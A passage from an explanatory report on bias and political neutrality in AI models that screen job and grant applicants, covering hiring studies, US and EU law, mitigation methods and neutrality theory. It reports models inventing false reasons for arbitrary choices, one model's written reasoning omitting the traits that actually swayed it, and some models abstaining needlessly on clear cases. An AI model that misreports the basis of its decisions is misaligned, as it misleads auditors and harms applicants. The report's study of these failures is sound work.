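The model makes errors at the same rate in both groups, but one in seven of the people it accepts from group A is unqualified, compared with more than one in four from group B.

The employer could ask for equal precision instead. If the model still accepts 32 qualified people from group B, it can then accept only about five of the 60 unqualified ones, or 9%. An unqualified applicant from group A would be more than twice as likely to get a job as an unqualified applicant from group B. The reason is a fixed relationship between these rates:

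FPR = TPR × p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision

Here, p is the share of applicants who are qualified, TPR is the share of qualified applicants the model accepts, and FPR is the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. p/(1 − p) is 1.5 for group A and 0.67 for group B, so equal precision requires FPR/TPR to be 2.25 times as high in group A. An imperfect model cannot have equal precision and equal error rates across groups with different shares of qualified applicants.

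*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) presents this result as a source of tension between individual and group fairness, but precision and error rates are both group measures. The conflict with individual fairness arises when the employer tries to equalise the outcomes. To accept 50 people from each group, the employer has to set a lower pass mark for group B, so two applicants with the same score can get different decisions. A perfect model would not remove this conflict, because it would accept 60 people from one group and 40 from the other.

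Under a common American rule of thumb, a group's acceptance rate should be at least four fifths of the highest rate for any group. In the example, 44 ÷ 56 is 79%, so the employer would fall just short even though the model's error rates are equal. The FTC lists this rule among the statistical methods it considers suspect.

Much of the political argument is about what causes the gap between the 60 and the 40. If "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, and those managers were prejudiced, the gap may be partly false. In that case, correcting for the prejudice would make the model more accurate. If the gap is real, equalising the outcomes means accepting some weaker applicants over stronger ones. Nobody can tell which is true from the model's scores alone.

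### Three hiring tests

In a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado had 20 models choose between two people. In 12 scenarios the person chosen got something good, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in another 12 something bad, such as a layoff or an eviction. Language models wrote the application letters, medical notes and other documents that the choices were based on.

Rozado tested each pair of documents twice. In one run, the first document had a woman's name and gender and the second had a man's. In the other, he swapped these labels. A model that ignores gender picks the same document both times, so it chooses the woman once and the man once. Women can be chosen more than half the time overall only if gender affects some of the choices.

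In the favourable scenarios, the models chose women in 56.4% of 23,983 choices and men in 43.6%, so a woman must have been chosen in both runs for at least 12.8% of the document pairs. When Rozado removed the gender field but kept the names, women's share fell to 54.1%. In the unfavourable scenarios, the models chose men 51.3% of the time. The only unfavourable scenario with a significant gap was a relationship dispute, in which the models more often blamed the man.

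The order of the candidates mattered slightly more than their gender. In the favourable scenarios, the first candidate in the prompt won 57.2% of the time. This is just as unfair to the person listed second, although it has nothing to do with politics. Rozado recommends repeating each decision with the candidates in random order and averaging the results.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) reports a much larger test of 29 models across 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices, each between two CVs. The candidates had different qualifications, and every CV stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. A statistical model then separated the effect of each trait from the effects of education, experience and skills.

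The 20 post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The advantage for women was worth about as much as an extra year of education. In earlier experiments with human employers, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive responses and disabled applicants 41% fewer. The comparison is rough because those employers were answering ordinary applications, not choosing between two CVs that listed each person's race and disability.

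Wang and colleagues also compared ten post-trained models with their base versions. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and it increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. This is good evidence that post-training changes how models treat these traits, but the percentages are large partly because the base models barely responded to anything in the CVs. Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification, by 235% to 352%.

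Part of the growth may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all. Across all the models in the study, being a woman counted for as much as 1.2 years of education in the base models and 1.0 years in the post-trained ones. The penalty for disability fell from 1.6 years of education to 0.5. Post-training made these traits matter more in absolute terms, but not clearly more relative to merit.

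The different treatment of disability may come from the training data. Wang and colleagues examined the safety examples used to post-train OLMo 3. Examples that argued for equal standing were 34% rarer for disabled people than for women or men as a group, and 40% rarer than for racial groups. This fits the results, but it is a correlation in a single family of models.

The third test, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, is closer to how a screening tool works. Fourteen models evaluated applicants one at a time for 6,007 real American job postings and answered yes or no on whether to offer each a phone interview. The applicants were in 24,024 pairs. Both applicants in a pair had identical records, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name.

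GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. The gap in a similar experiment with large American employers was 1.6 points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Ten of the 12 newer models tested on gender favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender, so an employer can avoid much of this problem by choosing its model carefully.

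### Why the results differ

All three studies found that recent models tend to favour women, but the size of the effect depends on the test. Asking a model to choose between two people exaggerates small preferences, because even a slight one can decide every close contest. When a model judges applicants one at a time, the same preference affects only those near the pass mark. Rozado's results also show that stating a person's gender has a stronger effect than giving only a name.

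The studies disagree more about race. Most of the models Rozado tested showed no significant racial preference. Across all the models, White candidates had a very small disadvantage, which disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. But each model made only about 1,200 favourable choices, spread over four ethnic groups, which is too few to reliably detect an advantage as small as the one Wang and colleagues found.

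The results do not match a consistent theory of fairness. Under individual fairness, changing a person's gender or race should make no difference. A model that favoured disadvantaged groups on principle would probably favour disabled candidates too, and a model that simply preferred women would protect them from layoffs as well as promote them. Nobody seems to have chosen this pattern, which makes it hard for either political side to defend. The studies did not test applicants' political views.

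### The retreat from disparate impact

The US government has been withdrawing support for group fairness. In June 2026, the Justice Department told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, that the commission's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The FTC issued its statement in August.

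Disparate impact is still part of Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination, and Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that individuals can still sue. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its screening software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Almost every Fortune 500 company uses that software, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

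The government may accuse employers of racial balancing if they compare results by race and adjust their tools, but employers who never check may lose a private lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department's opinion complicates the decision whether to keep testing.

An employer that believes in equal treatment but not in equalising outcomes still has a reason to measure outcomes by group. Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model and also monitoring results by group, since a gap can reveal unequal treatment that the hiding failed to prevent.

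### Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems. It defined a consequential decision as one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on access to education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on the cost or terms of any of these. A research grant like CRANE's does not clearly belong to any of these categories.

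The 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", which covered unlawful differences in both treatment and impact. Deployers also had to assess their systems, tell people when AI was helping to make a decision about them, and offer a way to appeal. The protected traits included race, sex, religion and disability, but not political opinion.

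The law's political stance is visible in one exemption, which allowed the use of AI to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. Supporters consider this a modest remedy for past exclusion, while critics consider it state-approved unequal treatment.

These duties never took effect. Colorado postponed them to 30 June 2026, then enacted a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May of that year. According to Spencer Fane's summary, the FTC also objects to the new version because it still exposes AI companies to liability for discriminatory outcomes that their customers cause.

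The FTC is concerned about the incentives the law creates. Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool in Colorado and fears a lawsuit if an employer rejects too many applicants from group B. The developer could protect itself by quietly raising group B's scores for every customer. It might also test for irrelevant criteria and remove them, which few people would object to. The law's effect depends on which response is cheaper and on how courts interpret discrimination.

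### Steering as deception

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain how federal consumer law applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In response, the FTC published a proposal in July, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Trump had already restricted which models federal agencies may buy, but the proposal concerns private companies' products generally.

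The FTC relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to do what users ask as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers a system toward another goal therefore misleads those customers.

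In the hiring example, an employer pays for a tool to find the best applicants. If the developer secretly lowers the pass mark for group B, it deceives the employer, even if it only wanted to comply with Colorado law. The developer can avoid liability by explaining the adjustment clearly enough to change what customers expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the developer may have to repeat the explanation.

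The FTC's theory of deception targets deliberate steering, not ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology. This excludes much of what the hiring studies measured, because nothing in them shows that developers intended to favour women or penalise disabled people. Under this theory, the FTC could punish a developer for a deliberate adjustment that makes results fairer, yet ignore a larger accidental bias.

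A disclosure rule is still attractive because it doesn't require anyone to decide which idea of fairness is right, and because a customer who knows about an adjustment can choose another product. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for consequential decisions deserve to know if it pursues unexpected goals. But Sayyed objects that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's established approach.

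### Objections from civil liberties groups

The deception theory assumes that a model has an accurate state that a developer can steer it away from. Three digital rights groups reject this assumption in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). Every useful model has gone through post-training, in which developers choose what counts as a good answer. The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning in medical diagnosis, where doctors can check the result. They argue that its meaning is less clear in judging job applications, and that it makes no sense as a description of a language model's overall behaviour.

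The hiring evidence partly supports them. The base models in Wang and colleagues' study barely responded to qualifications, so an employer would gain nothing by going back to a base model. But the argument is weaker for a specific product. If a company promises that its tool ignores race, but the tool adjusts scores by race, a court can find the promise false without defining accuracy for language models in general.

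The three groups also argue that the proposal punishes one political viewpoint. Its examples of improper goals include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "so-called 'equity'", which are concerns of the American left. The groups compare the proposal to an agency ordering newspapers to carry a warning if they put ideology before accuracy. They add that a later FTC could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

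The newspaper comparison is persuasive for a model's essays and answers, but it fits hiring scores less well, because a newspaper does not decide which of its readers get a job. The ACLU centres its argument on this distinction. It holds that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a model says, but that governments may regulate discrimination in hiring, housing or lending because it is conduct. On this view, a state could not force a chatbot to be politically neutral, but it could forbid an employer from using the same model to discriminate.

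The ACLU also says the FTC offers no evidence that reasonable consumers expect AI tools to break discrimination laws. An employer who buys a hiring tool presumably wants one that is legal to use. The FTC could answer that the employer still deserves to know how the developer made the tool comply, particularly when the federal government and the states disagree about what the law requires.

People also disagree about whether fairness adjustments reduce accuracy. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, by consumer lawyers at NCLC, rejects the idea that they do. Both sides can be right in different cases. Removing the job-search signal from LinkedIn's algorithm would have made its recommendations more accurate, but giving group B a lower pass mark when the scores are already sound would reduce accuracy. A rule that treats all adjustments alike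 will be wrong in one of these cases.

The proposal has drawn opposition from libertarians as well as the left. In *Public Comment re*, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute credit the FTC with drawing attention to the free-speech problems of state AI laws, but question whether federal regulators should decide what makes a model accurate.

### Whether the FTC can override Colorado

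Federal law overrides a state law when the two conflict, even if Congress has not said so. The FTC argues that a state law forcing companies to deceive their customers would conflict with Section 5. That argument is reasonable, but no one has shown that Colorado's law requires deception. A developer could adjust its tool to comply with the law and tell its customers about the change. The FTC accepts such disclosure as a way to avoid liability.

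Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could make a broader argument, because a state law can also be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one. The FTC might say that Colorado's law pushes developers toward adjustments too complicated to disclose properly. To succeed, it would probably need evidence of such adjustments, and the effects of a law that only encourages them are harder to prove.

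At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's policy statement as proposed. The two commissioners, both Republicans, had voted to publish it, and public comments closed on 31 July. Even a final version would create no new legal duties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement*, and would only show how the FTC intends to apply existing law. The main legal test would probably come when the FTC sues a company or a company uses the argument against Colorado.

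### Political opinions in EU law

European Union law gives applicants' politics more protection than the American laws in this dispute. Title VII does not cover political views, so a private employer can often reject someone for them unless state law forbids it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats information that reveals political opinions as sensitive, like information about health or religion. Organisations may process it only under an exception, such as when the person has explicitly consented or has clearly made it public.

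The EU's AI Act adds duties based on how organisations use a system. Recruitment is on its high-risk list, as are many uses in education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Developers of such systems have to manage risks, check their data for bias and allow for human oversight. Research grants are not on the list, so these duties might not apply to a tool like CRANE's.

These rules restrict what a model may learn about an applicant's politics, but they do not require the model to have a particular political stance or to have none. They can also make political bias harder to find, because an employer that does not record applicants' politics cannot compare how applicants with different views fare. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A swap test with invented applicants avoids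 most of this difficulty because it does not use any real person's opinions.

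## Ways of limiting a model's stance, and what each one changes

A deployer that wants to keep an applicant's politics out of a decision can delete the political details before the model reads the file. It can also tell the model to ignore them, use an altered model, let the model decline to choose, or add checks around the model. The best evidence on most of these methods comes from tests involving race and gender, and it may not apply to politics.

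### Removing cues from the file

The deployer masks a file by listing the details that could reveal an applicant's identity or politics, such as names, pronouns and party membership, and having software or a clerk delete them. When Rozado hid only the gender field, the models' preference for women shrank but did not disappear. Deleting the names too would help, but the rest of the text can reveal the same information.

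In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, keeping work history, education and skills identical. Five models estimated a salary for every version, and all five gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 1% to 2.8%. In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, the researchers separated the cues in the header (name, title and pronouns) from those in the descriptive wording, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women.

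The models played either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Male wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male header clearly did so in only four. Where the header had a detectable effect, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, so deleting it would have left much of the gap. But Keita and colleagues chose stereotyped wording, and the wording of real CVs may differ less between men and women.

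A single line in an anonymised CV can still reveal an applicant's background. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Mentioning a union, church or think tank could similarly reveal an applicant's politics.

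Masking can also hide qualifications, because political work can be relevant experience. Someone who ran an election campaign's data team would lose the best evidence of their skills. A funder like CRANE also cannot mask the subject of a proposal. If a model's stance on regulation affects how it scores research on software liability, deleting the applicant's name and affiliations won't remove that effect.

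### Telling the model to be unbiased

The easiest method is to add a sentence to the model's instructions. In earlier experiments with simple hiring prompts, such sentences almost eliminated differences by race and gender. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this would hold in more realistic conditions by having models decide whether to interview applicants whose CVs differed only in the name. They used four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

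With a simple prompt, four open models showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the anti-bias instructions the same. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across the tests, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men.

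Small changes to the task had unpredictable effects. The gap in the commercial models disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but returned when the prompt limited them to accepting the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gap, but the gap was about as large after they removed that language.

These results show that an anti-bias instruction can work in a test and then fail once the employer adds a paragraph about itself. Every condition included such an instruction, so the results do not show how large the gaps would have been without one. The instruction takes almost no effort to add, so the main danger is that a deployer trusts it and stops checking.

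Instructions about politics may work better for written text. In the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans found models' answers less slanted when the models were told to be neutral. Readers can notice slant in an essay, but a score of six out of ten looks the same whether or not politics affected it. The instruction can also be hard to write. "Ignore the applicant's party membership" is clear, but "be politically neutral" doesn't specify how important research on software liability is.

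### Removing an attribute inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop models from using race and gender at all. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers have found that a concept such as gender often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that activations for male and female applicants lie further apart along it. The method finds that direction and then removes the difference:

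1. The researcher gives the model invented decision cases that signal one group, then similar cases that signal the other, and averages the activations for each group.
2. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction. The researcher divides each number by its usual spread, so that a few very variable numbers do not dominate, and scales the result to a length of 1. Call it **u**.
3. The researcher measures how far each group's average lies along **u** and takes the halfway point, b.
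4. When the model reads a real CV, software moves every activation **v** to that halfway point:

**v′** = **v** − (**v**·**u** − b)**u**

**v**·**u** is the activation's position along the direction. In an invented example where activations have only two numbers, **u** is (0.6, 0.8) and the groups' averages lie at 5 and 1, so b is 3. A CV produces the activation (4, 2), whose position is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The software subtracts 1 × **u** and gets (3.4, 1.2), whose position is 3. The part of the activation at right angles to **u** stays the same. Karvonen and Marks applied this to race and gender together, in every layer and at every word.

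The racial gap in the four open models, including Mistral's 11-point gap, fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The directions came from invented cases that signalled race directly, yet the method also reduced the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college. The table shows how much accuracy the models lost on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

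| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

Setting the position to zero instead of the halfway point is simpler, but it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. An earlier attempt by other researchers to remove race from two smaller models only halved the bias and worked poorly when the prompt changed. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a deployer can use it on an open model but not on a commercial model it rents.

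Nobody has yet shown that this would work for politics. Tam found a direction in Llama that separates Republican from Democratic text, but pushing the model along it did not always produce text typical of the expected party. Political views also vary along more than one dimension, while Karvonen and Marks divided race and gender into two groups each.

Even a perfect edit would only hide the applicant's politics from the model, without changing which research the model rates as important. It could also make the model worse at judging proposals about politics, such as a study of the parties' voters, because the model could no longer tell the parties apart.

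### Training for balance

A developer can instead try to change the model's stance through post-training. It might collect requests from both political sides, rate answers higher when they treat both sides equally well, and train the model to give answers like those. Anthropic says that *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, plays a crucial role in training.

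This kind of training seems to work for written answers, judging by recent Claude models' near-perfect even-handedness scores. It could plausibly shift decisions too. Further training on Wikipedia or Grokipedia changed which users a small model was receptive to, and Ceron and colleagues found far more left-leaning than right-leaning text in OLMo 3's post-training data. A developer could start by balancing the two, although that would not guarantee equal treatment.

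The hiring evidence suggests that training can have unintended effects. Wang and colleagues found that post-training increased the weight models gave to gender, race and disability. Recent models prefer women and Black candidates, possibly because developers over-corrected when trying to prevent the opposite bias. Karvonen and Marks think more targeted training could eventually reduce some of these gaps.

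Training a model on scored decisions would limit its stance more directly than training it on essays. The developer could show the model the same application with a conservative and a progressive affiliation, and reward it for giving both the same score. This is harder when proposals concern contested subjects, because someone has to decide in advance which ones deserve equal scores. That decision would affect every customer, and none could easily undo it.

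### Refusing, giving several answers or asking a person

A model can avoid taking a stance by refusing the task. OpenAI (2025) rejected this approach for conversation in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the public rules for its models, arguing that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda". When a model refuses to help decide an application, the applicant has to wait or loses out.

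A model can also present several positions. That suits a briefing for an official, though someone has to decide which positions deserve space. It suits a scoring tool less well, since the tool has to produce one number. A funder could instead ask for two scores, one assuming that software liability is a useful policy and one assuming that it is harmful. If the proposal passes on one assumption and fails on the other, the result depends on politics and a person should decide.

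Handing cases to a person only works if the model can recognise the ones it should not decide. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of CVs written for 186 real job advertisements. In some pairs, one candidate had one to three more relevant qualifications than the other. In other pairs, the candidates were equally qualified, because both CVs were versions of a single CV, reworded and given different signs of race and gender. Nine models could pick a candidate or abstain.

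Most of the models made an arbitrary choice in more than 10% of the equal pairs instead of abstaining. They did worse when an award or a membership stated the candidate's race or gender than when only a name suggested it. Some models invented reasons for their choice, such as claiming that one CV was better formatted when the formatting was similar. The table gives the results of six models for software engineering jobs.

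| Model | Abstained when candidates were equal | Abstained when one was better | Chose the better candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 6% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 26% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 3% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 20% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 12% | 74% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent in the first column, but it also abstained on a quarter of the pairs with a clear winner. On real CVs from an online forum, it abstained on 57% of such pairs, so an employer would have to read most of those applications anyway. The larger models rarely abstained needlessly. Castleman and colleagues argue that models should lean towards abstaining when the stakes are high, because a person can still correct an abstention, while a wrongly rejected candidate has lost the opportunity.

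When the models had to choose between equal candidates, they generally picked White men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. When the models could abstain, they still picked women and Black candidates more often in the cases they decided. The study did not test political affiliations.

A funder that scores proposals one at a time can get a similar effect by sending borderline cases to people. For example, if each side submits 10,000 proposals and a leaning lowers one side's scores by 0.2 standard deviations, 793 of that side's proposals drop from above a pass mark at the median to less than 0.2 standard deviations below it. People who read every proposal in that band would see those 793 and another 793 from the other side, or about 8% of the total.

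That is a small burden for reaching everyone the leaning would have harmed. However, the funder has to know roughly how large the leaning is, and would need a wider band for a model that penalises some subjects much more than others. The reviewers should not see the model's score, because people in the budget experiment moved towards a slanted chatbot's views even when they had noticed the slant.

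### Panels, records, audits and appeals

A deployer can also leave the model as it is and build checks around it. One check is to average the scores of several models from different developers. This reduces the random variation of any single model, but it keeps any leaning the models share. If three models lower one side's scores by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, their average still lowers them by 0.2. Most tests place most models on the left, so a panel of popular models could easily share a left leaning.

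A majority vote has the same weakness. On pairs of CVs that differed in soft skills or educational credentials, Castleman and colleagues found that more than half of the models they tested made the same mistake about 12% to 13% of the time. A deployer could add a model with the opposite leaning, but a model's measured political position depends so much on the test that it would be hard to know whether the panel was balanced.

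Panels are more useful for finding disputed cases. When Claude gave pensions more than three times as much of Spain's social budget as GPT-4o did, a finance ministry would have known from the disagreement that the question needed a political decision. The deployer pays for every extra model, and people still have to settle the disagreements.

Records let people check decisions later. In the humanities grants case, the spreadsheet of questions and answers became important evidence against the government. But a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to hidden bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found that the model's written reasoning never mentioned either.

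A useful record contains the complete prompt, the application, the model's version and the output, so that an auditor can rerun the case with one detail changed. Keeping these records takes little effort, but they contain sensitive information about applicants that the deployer has to protect. The deployer may also need an agreement with the developer to keep the old version of the model available.

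An audit should use the deployer's full prompt, because Karvonen and Marks found gaps only after they added realistic details. Castleman and colleagues designed their method so that an employer can use its own job advertisements to generate new test CVs, which models cannot have seen in training. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these cover sex, race and ethnicity, not politics.

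Appeals let a rejected applicant get a new decision. They work best against obvious mistakes, such as ChatGPT's reason for cancelling the museum's heating and cooling grant. An applicant who misses the pass mark because of a small political leaning in the model can't tell from a single score, because the leaning is visible only when many cases are compared. Appeals therefore help more if the deployer looks for patterns among them and reopens similar cases. CRANE reassessed every application after the protests, including those of people who had not complained.

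### What the developers' own rules cover

The leading developers publish rules or aims for their models' political behaviour. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, the constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to create biological weapons, and otherwise mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values. It avoids this partly because Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy.

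That aim is broad enough to include decisions, since few people would trust a model that marked down job applications from their side. But Anthropic describes its training and testing in terms of Claude's "approach to political topics", and its even-handedness test measures written answers. A CV that mentions a union is not obviously a political topic. The constitution is evidence of what Anthropic intends, but Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it. A deployer therefore needs its own tests to find out how Claude scores applicants.

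OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revision, models should still approach questions objectively by default. Users and deployers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want to hear it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

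An example in the 2025 edition shows how much freedom this gives deployers. A deployer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, the correct answer under the Spec is no, followed by an argument against it. OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, with OpenAI's rules first, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's.

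The rule on objectivity mostly concerns how a model presents information, and its political examples are conversations about subjects such as taxes. But the order of authority applies to every task, so a model that follows it should generally apply a deployer's political criterion when it sorts grants or job applicants. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* defends this obedience by arguing that if models followed only the instructions OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale.

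One of OpenAI's highest principles could set a boundary. The 2025 edition promises that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that these principles have not changed. Sorting more than 1,000 grants by their connection to diversity might count as scaled exclusion, or as a government applying its spending policy. To enforce the principle in such a case, OpenAI would have to make the kind of moral judgement it says it wants to avoid.

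xAI's aims for Grok are different. Elon Musk has promised an AI that seeks the truth and is free of political bias, which he accuses other developers of building into their models. Grok's record is mixed. It did well on Anthropic's even-handedness test, yet in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Americans saw a stronger left slant only in OpenAI's models. In 2025, Grok also called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI changed its instructions. Such changes can pull a model away from its developer's stated aim overnight, including while a deployer is using it to score applications.

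Truth-seeking applies to some parts of a decision, such as whether an applicant has the degree a job requires. It helps less with criteria like CRANE's "importance of the threat or challenge", where two people can agree on all the facts and still give a proposal different scores.

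## What political neutrality could mean for a model

Developers promise models that are even-handed, objective or free of political bias, but a model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Political philosophers met the same difficulty when they asked whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. *Liberal Neutrality* (Patten, 2012) distinguishes three meanings of the word. A state has neutral **aims** if it does not set out to favour one side. Its policies have neutral **effects** if they do not make one side more successful than its rivals. The state gives neutral **treatment** if it helps or hinders every side to the same degree, however well each side then does.

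For a language model, the question about aims is what its developer and deployer intend. Researchers can check the model's outputs for unequal effects and unequal treatment.

### Three verdicts on one ranking

A city council that can fund only one of two 100-home proposals might ask a language model to rank them by their cost to the public. A housing association would rent its homes cheaply to people on the waiting list, which most left-wing residents prefer. A private builder would sell its homes to first-time buyers, which most right-wing residents prefer. The association needs a £12 million grant and would get £3 million in tax relief, while the builder needs a £10 million grant and would get £6 million in tax relief.

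Suppose the model counts the association's tax relief but overlooks the builder's. It puts the association's cost at £150,000 a home and the builder's at £100,000, so the builder wins. The model has unintentionally applied different rules to the two proposals. If it counts tax relief for both, the builder's cost rises to £160,000 and the association wins. But even with this equal treatment, if associations turn out cheaper every year, the left will keep getting the housing it prefers. The council could add a bonus to builders' scores until each side wins half the time, but then it would be deliberately helping one side.

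| How the model ranks the proposals | Aims | Treatment | Effects over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only the association's tax relief, by mistake | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |
| Counts tax relief for both | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Adds a bonus until each side wins half the time | Not neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |

Several disputes about real models depend on which test people have in mind. Models' preference for women in hiring passes the test of aims if no developer intended it, but fails the test of treatment. The officials who used ChatGPT to cancel humanities grants would fail the test of aims even if the model had answered every question perfectly.

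Patten argues that judging neutrality only by a policy's aims is too lenient. Suppose legislators give the majority's church official status because they expect citizens to respect a state that shares their religion, not because they believe the church's teachings. They don't want to promote one faith over another, yet most people would say the policy takes sides. Similarly, a developer might train a model to agree with the political majority just to sell more subscriptions.

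Requiring policies to have neutral effects is too strict, because almost every policy helps some ways of life more than others. Patten imagines a town that opens a public field to any team sport. If the town has many softball players and only a handful of cricketers, the cricketers may never have enough people for a game. Few people would accuse the town of favouring softball. Patten therefore prefers neutral treatment, which is also what swap tests and paired prompts measure.

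### Rawls on political liberalism

John Rawls, the American philosopher behind much of this debate, asked how people with deeply opposed but reasonable beliefs could all support one constitution, which *Rawls on political liberalism* (2011) quotes as his guiding question. His answer was an "overlapping consensus", in which each group accepts the same basic principles for its own reasons. For example, a Catholic and an atheist might both support freedom of religion without agreeing about God.

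Fisher and colleagues quote a passage in which neutrality may mean that the state does nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". A comprehensive doctrine is a person's whole outlook on what is right and good. Rawls claimed neutrality of aim for his theory, but not neutrality of effect. Critics such as Thomas Nagel objected that even Rawls's starting point favours individualists, who think the best life is following one's own path undisturbed. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), Rawls treats the charge of an arbitrary bias toward individualism as a misunderstanding.

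Patten notes that Rawls restricted neutrality to "constitutional essentials". Ordinary decisions, such as a choice between two housing schemes, do not fall into that category, so anyone who cites Rawls in favour of limits on the political stance of a model that ranks grant proposals needs a further argument.

Patten bases an argument for state neutrality on fairness. If a town spends heavily on a lacrosse stadium and on nothing comparable for anyone else, people who dislike lacrosse have to pay for other people's hobby and have less left for their own plans. Patten concludes that the state always has a reason to treat ways of life alike, although a stronger reason can outweigh it. This neutrality does not extend to people whose way of life would deny others the same freedom. Patten is writing about ways of life rather than political programmes, so the argument applies to a model's political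 stance only by analogy. The analogy is strongest when the model helps to distribute public money, because the losing side has paid for the winner's project.

### Raz's doubts

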